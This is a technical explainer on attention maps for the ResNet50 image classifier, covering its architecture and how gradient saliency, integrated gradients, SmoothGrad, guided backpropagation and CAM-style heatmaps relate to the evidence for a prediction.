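# Attention maps for a ResNet50 image classifier and how far they locate the evidence for a prediction

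## What does ResNet50 compute, and what is an attention map of it?

An attention map of an image classifier is a heatmap that scores the regions of one image by how much they have to do with the network's score for one class. People compute it after training, usually to learn why the network chose a label. *What is Saliency?*, a documentation page for the visualization library keras-vis, gives an example of why this matters. Suppose every training photograph of a bird also contains a tree with leaves. A network can then get the label right from the leaves alone. A heatmap with high scores on the leaves would reveal this, but the network's accuracy on similar photographs would not. It is harder to tell whether heatmaps reveal such problems reliably in practice, and the answer depends on what the network computes.

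He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet50 in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* as one of a family of networks with up to 152 layers. An ensemble from that family won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest. They trained ResNet50 on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1000 classes. It is small and old by current standards, but the widely used software frameworks PyTorch and Keras both supply it with trained weights, and its last few steps are simple enough to write down in full.

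### From pixels to a 7 by 7 grid

The input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. These numbers are adjusted pixel values. The Keras version, for instance, reverses the order of the colours and subtracts the ImageNet average from each, so zero means average colour instead of black.

The first layer is a convolution. It slides a small window over the image and, at each position, multiplies the numbers inside the window by a fixed set of weights (a filter) and adds up the products. ResNet50's first layer has 64 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so each filter has 147 weights. Each filter produces its own grid of numbers, called a channel of the layer's output, and the values in a channel for a given image form a feature map. The window moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), so the grids measure 112 by 112. Batch normalization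 then rescales and shifts each channel, using constants that are fixed after training, and the ReLU function, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, replaces negative numbers with zero. A max-pooling layer then keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 window, again with a stride of 2, which reduces each grid to 56 by 56.

The rest of the journey to the last feature maps consists of 16 residual blocks. Each block computes

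$$y = \text{ReLU}(x + F(x)),$$

where $x$ is the block's input and $F$ is a stack of three convolutions with windows of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 1 by 1. A convolution with a 1 by 1 window mixes the channels at one position and takes nothing from the neighbours. In the last two blocks the first of these shrinks 2048 channels to 512, the 3 by 3 convolution works on the 512, and the final one expands them to 2048 again. ReLU follows the first two convolutions directly, while the third has to wait for the addition. In the first block of each stage the number of channels changes, so $x$ itself goes through a 1 by 1 convolution before the addition. The other 12 blocks add $x$ as it stands.

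The network's depth depends on this addition. Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain networks without it and found that 34 layers did worse than 18, with 28.54% error on ImageNet against 27.94%. With the shortcut, 34 layers did better, with 25.03% error against 27.88%. They hypothesize that a block can learn a correction to its input more easily than a whole new representation.

| Step | Grid | Channels | Image pixels per grid step |
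|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 224 × 224 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 × 7 convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 |
| Max pooling | 56 × 56 | 64 | 4 |
| Stage 1, 3 blocks | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 |
| Stage 2, 4 blocks | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 |
| Stage 3, 6 blocks | 14 × 14 | 1024 | 16 |
| Stage 4, 3 blocks | 7 × 7 | 2048 | 32 |

Five steps in ResNet50 each halve the height and width of the grid. *No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling* (2022) lists them as four convolutions with a stride of 2 and one max-pooling layer. Together they shrink each side by a factor of $2^5 = 32$, leaving a grid of 49 cells with 2048 numbers in each. None of the numbers is negative, because the last operation is a ReLU. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the photograph, but pixels well outside that square can also affect the cell's numbers.

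### From the grid to a class

Global average pooling now replaces each of the 2048 feature maps by its mean. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of map $k$ in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$. A linear layer then gives every class $c$ a score:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w^c_k \, \frac{1}{49} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

The $w^c_k$ are 2048 learned weights for the class, and $b_c$ is a learned constant. This raw score is the logit. ResNet50 computes the logit from the last feature maps using only an average and a weighted sum, and the best known guarantees for its attention maps depend on this. The average also discards position, so rearranging the 49 cells leaves all 1000 logits unchanged.

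Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Whether a heatmap explains $s_c$ or $p_c$ matters because $p_c$ also depends on the logits of the other classes. If two classes have logits of 5 and 3, the first has a probability of 0.88. If the second logit rises to 5, that probability drops to 0.5, although the first logit hasn't changed. A map of the probability therefore mixes evidence for the class with evidence against other classes. It also fades as $p_c$ approaches 1, since the rate of change of $p_c$ with $s_c$ is $p_c(1-p_c)$, which is about 0.001 at a probability of 0.999. The keras-vis notebook *Attention on VGGNet (Saliency and grad-CAM)* replaces softmax with a linear output to avoid mixing in evidence against other classes, and most people do the same.

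The predicted label is the class with the largest logit, so it depends on how the logits compare, which a map of a single logit doesn't show. For example, a furry ear may raise the logits of two dog breeds equally. It will then show up in a map of either logit, even though it doesn't help decide between the breeds. Someone who wants to know why the network predicted one breed over the other could map the difference between the two logits instead.

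PyTorch's ResNet50 returns logits, while the Keras version returns probabilities unless the user sets `classifier_activation=None`, according to Keras' *ResNet models*. The same code can therefore produce a heatmap for a logit in PyTorch and for a probability in Keras.

### Gradients

Most attention maps start from a gradient. The gradient of a logit is the list of its rates of change: for each of the 150,528 input numbers, how much the logit would change per unit of change in that number while all the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train the network, obtains the whole list in one backward pass. It starts at the logit and works towards the image, and at each layer it multiplies in that layer's own rates of change. (At a ReLU the rate is 1 where the input was positive and 0 where it was negative.) The result $g$ has the same shape as the image, so one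 can display it as a picture. For a small change $\delta$ to the image $x$,

$$s_c(x + \delta) \approx s_c(x) + g \cdot \delta,$$

and the word "small" carries a lot of weight. The gradient describes the immediate neighbourhood of one image and promises nothing about what happens when a whole patch turns grey. The backward pass can also stop early, at the feature maps of some layer, and yield the gradient of the logit with respect to those.

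### Two networks with one name

"ResNet50" refers to at least two slightly different networks. They differ in which convolution has the stride of 2 that halves the grid in the first block of stages 2, 3 and 4. The table of architectures by He and colleagues specifies only the blocks where this happens. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes the standard block with the stride in the first 1 by 1 convolution, and the Keras code puts it there too. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* has the stride in the 3 by 3 convolution, and a comment in the code notes the departure from the original. This variant is called ResNet V1.5. According to NVIDIA's *ResNet50 v1.5 for PyTorch*, it is about half a percentage point more accurate but slightly slower.

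The difference affects heatmaps more than half a point suggests. In the Keras version, a 1 by 1 window moves two positions at a time in each direction, so it reads only one position in four. The shortcut has the same window and stride, so it reads the same positions. The next block therefore uses only 784 of the 3136 positions in the output of stage 1. The gradient of any logit at the other 2352 is exactly zero for every photograph, so a gradient map at that layer has a regular pattern of holes caused by the stride alone. The pixels under those holes still affect the logits, because earlier 3 by 3 convolutions have spread their influence to neighbouring positions. In the PyTorch version, the 3 by 3 windows overlap and cover every position. Both versions end in a 7 by 7 grid with 2048 channels.

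The weights also vary, since PyTorch offers two trained sets for its ResNet50, with 76.13% and 80.858% accuracy on ImageNet. Both sets have the same architecture and 25,557,032 parameters, but they come from different training recipes. The newer set is now the default, though much published work predates it. An attention map is computed with one set of weights, so a result about "ResNet50" may not hold for the other.

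### The name "attention map"

In machine learning, "attention" more commonly refers to the attention weights in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The network computes these weights for every input and uses them to set how much information each position takes from every other position, so altering them changes the output. ResNet50 has no such weights. Its attention maps come from a separate calculation that doesn't affect the prediction, so a map can be very wrong about the network.

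The older usage of "attention map" is nevertheless well established. *Paying More Attention to Attention* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) applied the term to convolutional networks, including ResNets, and defined two kinds of map. The first sums the absolute values of a layer's activations over all channels, and the second is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input. The first kind rests on the paper's stated assumption that large activations are important. It also doesn't depend on the class, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat gets the same map for "dog" as for "cat". Zagoruyko and Komodakis intended the maps as a training aid. When they trained a small network to imitate the activation maps of a larger one, its error on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, fell from 8.77% to 7.93%. The maps therefore carry information about a network, but this experiment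 could not test whether they mark what a particular prediction rests on.

In keras-vis, "attention map" refers to class-specific heatmaps, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on. The library dates from 2016 and was last updated in 2022. Its README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Keras Visualization Toolkit*, lists saliency maps, class activation maps and activation maximization. A saliency map shows the gradient of a class score at each pixel. For class activation maps the library uses Grad-CAM, which combines the last feature maps with gradients. keras-vis' *What is a Class Activation Map?* introduces it as "another way of visualizing attention over input". Activation maximization produces a synthetic image that raises a unit or class score, not a heatmap of a photograph. The library's own attention examples use VGG16, an older network whose final layers differ from ResNet50's.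 tf-keras-vis, a similar toolkit for newer versions of Keras, still calls its saliency and Grad-CAM heatmaps "attention images".

### Three meanings of "evidence"

"The evidence for the prediction" can mean the pixels to which the score is sensitive, terms that add up to the score and each have a place in the image, or the regions whose removal would change the score. A coloured overlay looks the same in all three cases. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorts methods similarly, into those that report only a gradient, those that divide a difference in score among the pixels, and those that alter parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

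They differ even for a simple linear score. Suppose an image has only two inputs and its score is $s = 3x_1 + x_2$. In this image $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$, so $s = 2$. Suppose the typical values over many images are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value in this image | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Term in the sum | 0 | 2 |
| Drop in score if 0 replaces the input | 0 | 2 |
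| Drop in score if the typical value replaces it | −3 | 0 |

Different measures of importance give different results here, all of them correct. $x_1$ is three times as important as $x_2$ by the gradient, but by the sum it contributes nothing and $x_2$ accounts for the whole score. If "removal" means putting in a typical value, $x_2$ is irrelevant and removing $x_1$ raises the score from 2 to 5, so the present value of $x_1$ is evidence against the class.

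The terms in this sum depend on where zero is set for each input. If we measure both inputs from their typical values, 1 and 2, the same score becomes $s = 3(x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 2) + 5$. The terms are now −3 and 0, with a constant of 5 that belongs to neither input. The function and the image are unchanged, and the gradient is still 3 and 1. Keras makes the same kind of shift when it subtracts the average colour, so an explanation that multiplies each pixel value by its gradient depends on where the preprocessing put zero. Molnar similarly warns that when a method compares an image with a reference image, the choice of reference has a big effect on the result.

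In a linear score, an input's term equals the effect of removing that input, provided both are measured against the same reference. ResNet50 is not linear, so the two can differ. For example, a max-pooling layer computes a maximum, such as $s = \max(x_1, x_2)$. If both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the score at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Removing one input at a time therefore shows no effect, although the two inputs together account for the whole score. A photograph of two birds could well behave this way if either bird is enough for the label.

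Molnar objects that these explanations have no ground truth, which seems right for an ordinary photograph, since nobody has a list of the pixels ResNet50 relied on. But each of the three meanings has its own check. One can change a pixel slightly, add up the terms, or cover a region and run the network again. Many disappointments with attention maps come from computing one of these quantities and reading it as another. The person with the birds and the leaves mostly wants to know about removal, that is, whether the score would stay high without the tree. The method that needs the least computation, a single backward pass, measures sensitivity instead.

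## What does the gradient of a class score show about the pixels?

A saliency map scores each pixel by how steeply a class score responds to a small change in that pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) proposed it as a way to rank the pixels of one photograph by their influence on one class. In a linear score, the size of a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel matters, and Simonyan and colleagues use the gradient in place of the weights near a given photograph. A pixel with a large value therefore needs to change very little to move the score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object in trained networks, but the calculation does not guarantee this.

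### From the gradient to a picture

For ResNet50 the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network, choose a class, and backpropagate from its logit to the input. The resulting gradient $g$ has 224 × 224 × 3 values.
2. Drop the signs.
3. At each pixel, keep the largest of the three colour values, so that $M_{ij} = \max_k |g_{ijk}|$.
4. Rescale the 224 × 224 values to the range of the display and apply a colour scale.

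Plotting code usually divides a map by its own maximum, so a few extreme pixels can make the rest look black. Many programs clip the highest values to prevent this. Dividing by the maximum also makes a weak gradient look as bright as a strong one, so brightness can't be compared between maps. The maps published in 2013 were averages over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, so a map from a single backward pass will probably look rougher.

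Taking absolute values in step 2 is a choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls both the signed and the absolute gradient saliency maps. A positive sign means that a higher pixel value would raise the score, not that the pixel's current value counts in favour of the class. A filter that responds to edges has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so the outline of a light bird on a dark background can produce a positive line next to a negative one. The two lines swap places if the bird is dark and the sky is light. Absolute values turn both lines into one bright outline. The signs also affect how the colours combine. Gradients of 2, −2 and 0 in the three colours give 2 by the maximum in step 3, but 0 if they are added with their signs.

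Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to find objects. They took the pixels above the map's 95th percentile as samples of the object's colours and those below the 30th as samples of the background's, and a colour segmentation algorithm used these samples to separate the two. They added the segmentation because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. This method located objects with 46.4% error in the 2013 ImageNet contest, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from labelled boxes. So the largest gradients tend to fall on the object, at least in the older network they used. Because the test measures localization, a network that relied on the background would have done badly even with a perfectly faithful map.

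### Logit or probability

Differentiating softmax shows what changes when someone maps the probability $p_c$ instead of the logit $s_c$:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Big( \nabla s_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla s_j \Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the gradient of the class's logit minus the average gradient of all 1000 logits, weighted by their probabilities. The furry ear that raises the logits of two dog breeds equally is therefore much dimmer in a map of either breed's probability than in a map of its logit, provided both breeds are likely. Mapping the logarithm of the probability removes the factor $p_c$ but keeps the subtraction.

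Simonyan and colleagues used logits, which they call unnormalised class scores, because they were also synthesizing images that maximize a class. An optimizer can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores, and when they tried maximizing the probability, the images were "not visually prominent". This argument is weaker for saliency maps, because a user may want to see the evidence against other classes, but a map of the logit still has the advantage of not fading.

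### When the gradient is zero

A small function shows how an input can matter a great deal and still have no gradient. Let

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises in step with $x$ until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so a saliency map would leave this input black. Yet the output would fall from 1 to 0 if $x$ dropped to 0. This is saturation. Multiplying by the input, a common variation on the saliency map, doesn't help. Gradient times input assigns to input $i$ the value

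$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which here is $2 \times 0 = 0$. It estimates how much the score would fall if the input went to zero, but it does so with the slope at the photograph and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way down.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a method that follows the slope along the way. It is called integrated gradients, and it starts from a baseline image $x'$ and blends it gradually into the photograph $x$:

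$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the way to 2 and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. With many inputs, the values always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps bring it within 5%, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019). Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. Gradient times input is the crudest version, with a baseline of zero and a single step taken at the photograph itself.

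The result depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the same function at the same $x = 2$ gives 0.5, and with any baseline of 1 or more it gives 0. In a photograph, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the photograph and the baseline agree. With a black baseline, a bird's black beak gets no score, even if the beak is what identifies the species. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* mentions a black image as the recommended choice but calls the question open. A baseline of zeros is black if the zeros are set before preprocessing and average grey if they are set after, so two people who report using zeros may have used different images. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) assumes a baseline with a score near zero, which lets the map divide up the prediction itself. ResNet50's logit for a grey square need not be near zero, and if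 it isn't, the map divides up only the difference between the logits for the photograph and the square.

The straight path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The straight path gives each input 0.5. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is still zero. Both pairs add up to 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) argued from axioms that the straight path stands out, and the 2018 survey repeats its claim that only integrated gradients satisfies certain desirable axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It replaces them with four new sets of axioms,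 each of which singles out the method within a class of attribution methods. These results settle how to divide the difference in output between the baseline and the input once someone has chosen the baseline and accepted the axioms, but they don't show that the shares match what happens when pixels are removed. The 2017 paper also acknowledges that it doesn't address interactions between inputs, and $x_1 x_2$ consists entirely of such an interaction.

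### Averaging over noise

Raw saliency maps of photographs tend to look like scattered dots with a faint object somewhere among them. *SmoothGrad* (2017) proposed adding random noise to the photograph many times and averaging the resulting maps:

$$\text{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is usually 10 to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). With enough samples, the average gradient approaches the gradient of the network's mean score over noisy copies of the image, rather than its score on the original image.

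For the saturated function above, a noisy copy of $x = 2$ has a slope of 1 only if the noise pushes it below 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$ this happens to about 2% of copies, so SmoothGrad gives 0.02. With $\sigma = 1$ it gives 0.16, and with $\sigma = 2$ it gives 0.31. None of these values is the right one, because each is the average slope over a neighbourhood of a different size.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain both the dots and the smoothing in terms of frequency. By frequency they mean how quickly the score oscillates as the value of a single pixel changes, not how fine the detail in the image is. Taking a gradient multiplies every component of the score by its frequency. Suppose a score contains a slow wave, $\sin(2\pi x)$, and a tiny ripple, $0.01 \sin(200\pi x)$. The ripple never changes the score by more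 than 0.01, but it is 100 times as fast, so it contributes as much to the gradient as the wave does, with a slope that also reaches $2\pi$. Smoothing with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks a component of frequency $\omega$ by a factor of $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the ripple almost vanishes and the wave keeps 99.8% of its slope. With $\sigma = 1$, the wave almost vanishes too.

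A SmoothGrad map shows a band of frequencies set by the noise level $\sigma$. Mehrpanah and colleagues find that the version that averages squared gradients weights each frequency $\omega$ by $\|\omega\|^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2}$. This weight peaks at a frequency of $1/(2\sqrt{2}\,\pi\sigma)$, so doubling the noise halves the frequency that dominates the map. Their example maps for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet change visibly with the noise level, and they prove that maps from the squared version can contradict each other at different values of $\sigma$. They warn that people are tempted to pick the noise level whose map looks the way they expected. They also show that the sign of a gradient averaged along the path of integrated gradients can depend on how far the averaging reaches, so a negative value in a signed map is not reliable evidence against the class.

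Noise also pushes some pixel values outside the range a photograph can have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the share at up to 12.62% and attributes noise that remains in the smoothed map to it. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a study of convolutional networks for weather forecasting, finds that noise in the input shifts features of a map sideways. If the same happens with photographs, averaging the shifted maps would blur a sharp spot into a wide one.

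The case for smoothing rests partly on how the maps look. *SmoothGrad* reports better "visual coherence" when the averaging is combined with other gradient methods, and a further improvement when the network is also trained with noise. But training with noise produces a different network, and coherence is judged by eye. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that smoothing may move an explanation away from the original model. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it is still uncertain whether the noise in gradient maps encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method. In the ripple example, the ripple is a real part of the function but has little to do with why the score is high.

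### Guided backpropagation

Another way to get a cleaner picture is to change the backward pass itself. At a ReLU with input $X$, ordinary backpropagation lets the signal $R$ from the layer above through wherever $X$ was positive. DeconvNet, an earlier visualization method, ignores $X$ and lets the signal through wherever $R$ is positive. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this rule is the only substantive difference between DeconvNet and a gradient. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which requires both conditions:

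$$R_{\text{below}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}(X > 0) \cdot \mathbf{1}(R > 0).$$

Here is the effect on four units:

| Forward input $X$ | Signal $R$ from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each of ResNet50's 49 ReLUs. *Striving for Simplicity* found the resulting images sharper and cleaner than DeconvNet's, but they no longer show the gradient of the score. Take $s = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$, which is always zero. For a positive $x$, the gradient is $1 - 1 = 0$. Guided backpropagation drops the −1 and gives 1, even though $x$ has no effect on $s$. Positive and negative weights partly cancel in a trained network, so the same kind of error can occur there on a larger scale. In later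 tests, much of the image remained when random numbers replaced the trained weights.

### What the shortcuts do to the gradient

ResNet50's residual blocks affect how erratic its gradient is. Since a block adds its input $x$ to the correction $F(x)$, the matrix of rates of change of its output $y$, the Jacobian, is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = D \, \big(I + F'(x)\big).$$

$F'$ is the Jacobian of the three convolutions, and $D$ sets the signal to zero wherever $x + F(x)$ was negative. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the shortcut, which carries the gradient back unchanged. This is added to the gradient that passes back through the convolutions. In the four blocks whose shortcut has its own convolution, that convolution's weights replace $I$. Multiplying out all 16 blocks gives $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ terms, and many of them pass through only a few convolutions.

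Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied what happens without the shortcuts. They built networks with one input, one output and random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values. In a plain network of 24 layers, the gradients at neighbouring inputs looked unrelated, like white noise, while in a 50-layer network with shortcuts they kept much of their structure. This matches the theory, in which the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs of a plain network is $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers, or less than one in 16 million for 24 layers. With shortcuts and batch normalization, the correlation shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. For 100 layers the predicted correlation is about 0.1, or 0.7 if each block's correction is scaled down to a tenth.

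This correlation compares the gradients for two different inputs, so it is relevant to how well a map holds for images slightly different from the one it came from. If an invisible change to the photograph changes the gradient completely, a ranking of the pixels means very little. The correlation doesn't directly explain why a map looks grainy, because graininess is a difference between neighbouring pixels in one map. ResNet50's gradients should be more correlated than those of a plain network of the same depth, but the proofs cover only random weights and simplified blocks without the final ReLU. Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same pattern in convolutional networks on small photographs. They expect shattering to decrease with training, but they didn't prove that it does.

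### Grids and fine-grained noise

Some of the graininess comes from the layers that shrink the grid. In the Keras version of ResNet50, the 1 by 1 convolutions with a stride of 2 make the gradient zero at three quarters of the positions after each of stages 1, 2 and 3. In the photograph, the resulting patterns repeat every 8, 16 and 32 pixels, respectively. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, describe the effect for a single such layer. It caused noise in the images they tried to reconstruct from a network's activations by following the gradient.

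The PyTorch version has no such holes, but its 3 by 3 windows overlap unevenly. With a stride of 2, some positions fall into one window and others into two or four. Even if all the weights were equal, this overlap would make the gradient vary by up to a factor of four between neighbours. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) attributes such patterns to the backward pass, where a strided convolution becomes a transposed convolution, an operation that enlarges a grid and tends to produce checkerboards.

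Max pooling has a similar but irregular effect, because each window passes its gradient only to the position that held the largest value, which depends on the photograph. ResNet50's max pooling layer has 3,136 windows over 12,544 positions, so at least three quarters of the positions in every channel receive no gradient.

In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, the same group at Bremen (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) then tried to remove the checkerboards. Their minimal example applies a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 to an image of ones, in steps of two. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at one position in each 2 by 2 block and 1 elsewhere, whatever the image contains. Their simplest remedy averages four copies of the backward signal, shifted by up to one position in each direction. In PyTorch's ResNet50, this lowered the total variation of gradient maps, a measure of the differences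 between neighbouring values, by 13.2%. Replacing the strided layers with trained substitutes lowered it by 8.2% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.05% instead of 76.15%. Averaging in the forward pass as well lowered it by 16.3%, but accuracy fell to 73.00%. These reductions are for maps at hidden layers. In the paper's examples from the smaller ResNet34, the checkerboard is strong at hidden layers, while the maps at the pixels look smooth.

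"Artifacts" is not quite the right word for these grids, because a stride does make a network more sensitive at some positions than at others, and the map shows this correctly. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may rely on fewer pixels than their substitute, which would explain why the smoother maps did worse in one of their removal tests. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) addresses the same grids in inherently interpretable networks by changing their downsampling. This seems a more faithful fix than the one in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017), which sets the stride to 1 only in the backward pass and so produces a clean map that does not describe the network actually in use.

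In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a map consists of fine detail, meaning high frequencies across the image. They found more of it in maps from gradient methods than in maps from methods that only alter the image and record the output. An untrained ResNet50 had nearly the same profile as a trained one, so training isn't the cause. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the fine detail, which they attribute mainly to max pooling. However, their network was ResNet50V2, a later design. In Keras, its shortcuts shrink the grid with "max pooling" over windows of one position, which skips positions without taking a maximum. Their replacement also changed strided convolutions. In VGG16, max pooling produced less fine detail with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2. In ResNet50, stride may therefore contribute as much to the fine detail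 as taking the maximum does.

Their remedy, FORGrad, removes all detail in the gradient above a cut-off. They score the result by inserting and deleting pixels in the order of the map and subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better:

| Method | Score before | Score after filtering | Seconds per 100 images, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
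| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 46.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 8.25 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41.5 |

VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies instead of their mean, does not improve with filtering. A filtered saliency map scores better than unfiltered SmoothGrad and takes about a fiftieth of the time to compute. Muzellec and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise this same score, though on other images, so some improvement was to be expected. On a second removal score, filtering changed the saliency map's result from 0.40 to 0.39. They attribute this to a bias of that score towards fine-grained maps, and random maps did show such a bias. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) accepts pooling as the likely cause of the poor scores and includes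 FORGrad among the methods it compares.

They also argue that the fine detail carries no information, because the filtered gradient predicts small changes in the network's output almost as well as the full one. The strength of this evidence depends on which changes to the image are tested. If a whole region is brightened, the gradient values that alternate from pixel to pixel nearly cancel, so filtering them out makes little difference to the prediction. But a change that alternates in the same way would move the score, and the filtered gradient would not predict that effect.

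The best cut-off for gradient times input was 10 cycles per image, which removes patterns that repeat more often than about every 22 pixels. The gradient map with the best score has therefore lost most of the resolution that distinguished it from a map of ResNet50's last layer, where each cell spans 32 pixels.

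## How is a class heatmap made from the last layer of ResNet50?

ResNet50's last feature maps have only 49 cells each, but the logit is just a weighted sum of their averages, so it can be split exactly into one share per cell. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM use different formulas but produce the same split at this layer. Turning this split into the coloured picture people look at takes several more steps, each of which discards some information.

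### Three formulas

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM. ResNet50 averages each feature map over the grid and then multiplies the averages by the weights for a class. Both steps are linear, so one can reverse their order by applying the weights in every cell first and averaging at the end. The intermediate result is a map:

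$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w^c_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad s_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}.$$

Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum and set the bias $b_c$ to zero, so the values in their map add up to the score. ResNet50 already ends in average pooling and a single linear layer, but older networks such as VGG end in several fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input. Zhou and colleagues had to replace these layers with average pooling and a single linear layer, then train the network further. This raised the share of images for which VGG's top five predictions were all wrong from 11.4% to 12.2%.

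Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted a method that works without rebuilding the network. Instead of reading the weights from the final layer, they average the gradient of the logit over each feature map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad G^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

A gradient exists at every layer of every such network, so Grad-CAM also works on VGG and on networks that write captions.

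HiResCAM, from Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leaves out the averaging and multiplies gradient and activation in each cell:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

This is gradient times input from the previous section, applied to the feature maps instead of the pixels.

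### Why they agree at ResNet50's last layer

In the formula for the logit, each activation $A^k_{ij}$ appears exactly once, multiplied by $w^c_k/49$. Its gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{49}.$$

The right-hand side contains neither $i$ nor $j$, so within one feature map the gradient is the same in all 49 cells. It doesn't contain any activations either, so it is also the same for every photograph. Averaging 49 equal numbers changes nothing, which gives $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k/49$ and, before Grad-CAM's ReLU,

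$$\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = H^c_{ij} = \frac{M^c_{ij}}{49}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} H^c_{ij} = s_c - b_c.$$

So the CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps differ only by a factor of 49, and the shares of the 49 cells add up exactly to the logit minus its bias. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that CAM and Grad-CAM agree. Draelos and Carin extend this result to HiResCAM and list ResNets among the networks it covers.

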